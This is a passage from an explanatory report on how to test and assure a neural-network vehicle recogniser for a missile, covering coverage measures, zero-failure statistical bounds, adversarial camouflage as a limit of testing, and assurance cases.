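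One image per combination is seldom enough. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a combination that triggers an ordinary software fault usually has to appear only once in the tests, whereas a model learns from repeated examples. They are discussing training data, but repetition matters in testing too. If the recogniser misses one in five tanks in rain, a test with a single image of a tank in rain has an 80% chance of not revealing the problem. A report should therefore give the number of images for each combination as well as the percentage of combinations covered.

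### Covering a learned map of the inputs

Some differences between images are hard to describe as conditions. Byun and colleagues instead use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a few numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, with similar images usually close together. They divide each coordinate into k ranges containing equal shares of the training data, and count the cells that the tests reach:

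map coverage = (cells containing at least one test) / kᵈ

where d is the number of coordinates. On a map of MNIST digits with two coordinates and ten ranges for each, 45 test images covered 34 of the 100 cells. The researchers had deliberately left out all the 2s and 6s. When they used the autoencoder to turn empty cells back into images, some of the images showed the missing digits. An uncovered neuron offers no such direct clue about what to test next.

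The number of cells grows quickly with the number of coordinates. In their main experiments, Byun and colleagues used seven coordinates with up to six ranges each. Six ranges give 279,936 cells, and a suite of 10,000 images could cover at most 3.6% of them. Input distribution coverage, a related measure that Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested, counts combinations of a few coordinates at a time. With seven coordinates and six ranges, there are only 756 pairs of ranges to cover. This measure predicted the share of faults found about as accurately as surprise coverage did.

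Byun and colleagues built test suites by going through a large pool of images in random order and keeping each one that increased coverage. The table compares these suites with suites chosen at random and with suites made up of the images the network was least certain about.

| Task and network | Failures among random tests | Among tests chosen for map coverage | Among the least certain images |
|---|---|---|---|
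| Driving, LeNet | 16% | 47% | 66% |
| Driving, Network-in-Network | 17% | 65% | 78% |
| Driving, ResNet-32 | 17% | 40% | 56% |
| MNIST, LeNet | 11% | 7% | 41% |
| MNIST, Network-in-Network | 12% | 8% | 31% |
| MNIST, ResNet-32 | 11% | 8% | 41% |

Map coverage was much better than random selection for driving, worse for MNIST, and about the same for CIFAR-10. The driving tests came from different conditions from the training data, which favoured a method that selects unfamiliar images. Map coverage might help in the same way when testing a recogniser that is moving to a new region. But choosing the images with the least certain predictions found more failures on every network, and combining that method with any coverage criterion found fewer than using it alone.

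The result also depends on the autoencoder that produces the map. An autoencoder trained on summer images may not place snow images sensibly, so a report on map coverage should identify the autoencoder as carefully as the recogniser.

### Whether inputs in the same cell behave alike

Full neuron coverage does not show that testing is complete, because inputs that activate the same neuron may not all succeed or fail together. Combinatorial coverage has the same problem. Two images of a distant tank on wet sand belong to the same combination, but the recogniser might label one correctly because the tank's engine is hot and miss the other because its engine is cold. The experiment with rotated digits showed this directly, since the network often failed on covered images.

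The objection also applies to learned maps. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct whole images, and a distant tank occupies only a few pixels. The autoencoder could reconstruct the surrounding field well but lose the details that distinguish a tank from a lorry, so images of both might end up in the same cell.

Combinations of conditions have a practical advantage over neurons because people can understand what is missing. Rain is a condition in the requirements, so if the test set has no images of tanks in rain, a test team can take some. The team can also take many images for each combination and measure how often the recogniser fails, without assuming that it handles them all the same way.

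### What a run of tests without failures can prove

A statistical bound avoids the objection altogether. Suppose that a component fails on a fraction p of inputs in use, and that evaluators draw n test inputs independently from the same mix of inputs. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, they set this chance to 5%:

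(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 3,000 tests with no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If it were higher, the chance of 3,000 passes would be less than 5%.

The invented recogniser made mistakes on 2% of the field images, so this bound cannot apply to its overall failure rate. It could apply to one especially dangerous failure, labelling a civilian vehicle as a tank. If evaluators show it 3,000 civilian vehicles and it never makes this mistake, they can claim that it mislabels fewer than about 0.1% of civilian vehicles this way. A single mistake would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%.

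The calculation is simple, but its conditions are easy to break:

- **The tests must be independent.** If the 3,000 images are frames from 30 vehicles, and the frames of each vehicle all succeed or fail together, there are really only 30 tests. The limit is then about 10%.
- **The sample must match the claim.** If only 60 of the 3,000 vehicles are ambulances, the limit for ambulances is about 5%.
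- **The model must stay the same.** If engineers retrain the recogniser after a failure, they need a new run of tests, with images that they did not use for retraining.

A random sample can also miss rare conditions. If one civilian vehicle in 5,000 is of a type that the recogniser always labels as a tank, a sample of 3,000 has a 55% chance of containing none. Combinatorial coverage would reveal the gap if the vehicle type were on the list. Evaluators should keep images added to fill such gaps separate from the random sample, because they would change its mix.

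### When an enemy changes the inputs

The bound also assumes that the mix of inputs will stay the same in use, but an enemy can change it deliberately. Suppose a recogniser finds every tank without a heat-masking net but misses 80% of those with a certain type of net. If one in 1,000 tanks in the evaluation images has that net, the overall miss rate is 0.08%. If the enemy then puts the net on half its tanks, the miss rate rises to 40%.

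Changes in tactics can have the same effect. An enemy might park tanks among buses or leave their engines off until dark. It also has reason to look for the conditions in which the recogniser fails and use them as often as possible, so the original sample is an especially poor guide.

Testing each condition separately helps when the enemy changes only how often it uses a known method. Evaluators can recalculate the total from the miss rate in each condition:

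overall miss rate = Σ (share of tanks in a condition × miss rate in that condition)

This does not work for a new type of net, because nobody has measured its miss rate and samples collected before the net existed cannot provide a bound on that rate. Coverage measures have the same weakness. Lanus and Freeman warn that sufficient training data and tests may become insufficient when the environment changes. A test team can devise camouflage to try to defeat the recogniser, but the results apply only to the methods the team tries.

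### Fitting the evidence into an assurance case

The evidence described so far supports several different claims, which an assurance case states separately. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), several of whom work in the US Department of Defense's AI office, define an assurance case in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. Their main claim for any system is that it will do what users intend, within its defined scope and without unacceptable risk, throughout its life. Developers divide this into smaller claims and gather evidence for each.

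The table shows part of a case for the invented recogniser.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The tested network is the one in the missile | Matching outputs on both computers for the same images | A later conversion or update |
| The tests include every pair of required conditions | Combinatorial coverage, with the number of images for each pair | An important condition that nobody recorded |
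| The test images are about as varied as field images | Neuron coverage and map coverage, compared with random field suites | Field images from only one season |
| The recogniser labels fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a tank | 3,000 independent random tests without such a mistake | Related images, or a change in the vehicles it meets |
| The recogniser can find tanks despite known camouflage | Separate miss rates for each type of net | A new type of net |

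Neuron coverage appears in only one row, where it is supporting evidence. The claims about civilian vehicles and camouflage would be just as strong without it, but no coverage figure could replace the random tests if the evaluators removed them.

Kapusta and colleagues require reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and when an unexpected risk appears. They list retraining as a common type of change, and deceptive data from an adversary as a risk to assess. They do not set an acceptable level of risk or prescribe particular tests, so the developer and the people who approve the system have to agree on both.

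A 2024 presentation by Lanus, Lee and Freeman, which has the same title as Cody and colleagues' paper, gives the example of a model trained in the desert that a military user wants to send to the Arctic. The user can deploy the model if its training data cover the new conditions well enough, or switch to another model if that model's data cover them better. Otherwise, a person should oversee the model where the data have gaps, while engineers collect images to fill them. The decision would also need test results from the Arctic, because a network can fail often even on covered inputs, as the rotated digits showed.

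Retraining makes only some rows of the table out of date. If the supplier replaces model 4.2 with model 4.3, the test images still contain the same combinations of conditions and occupy the same cells on the learned map, so those figures remain correct. The team has to repeat the comparison between computers and measure neuron coverage and every failure rate again.
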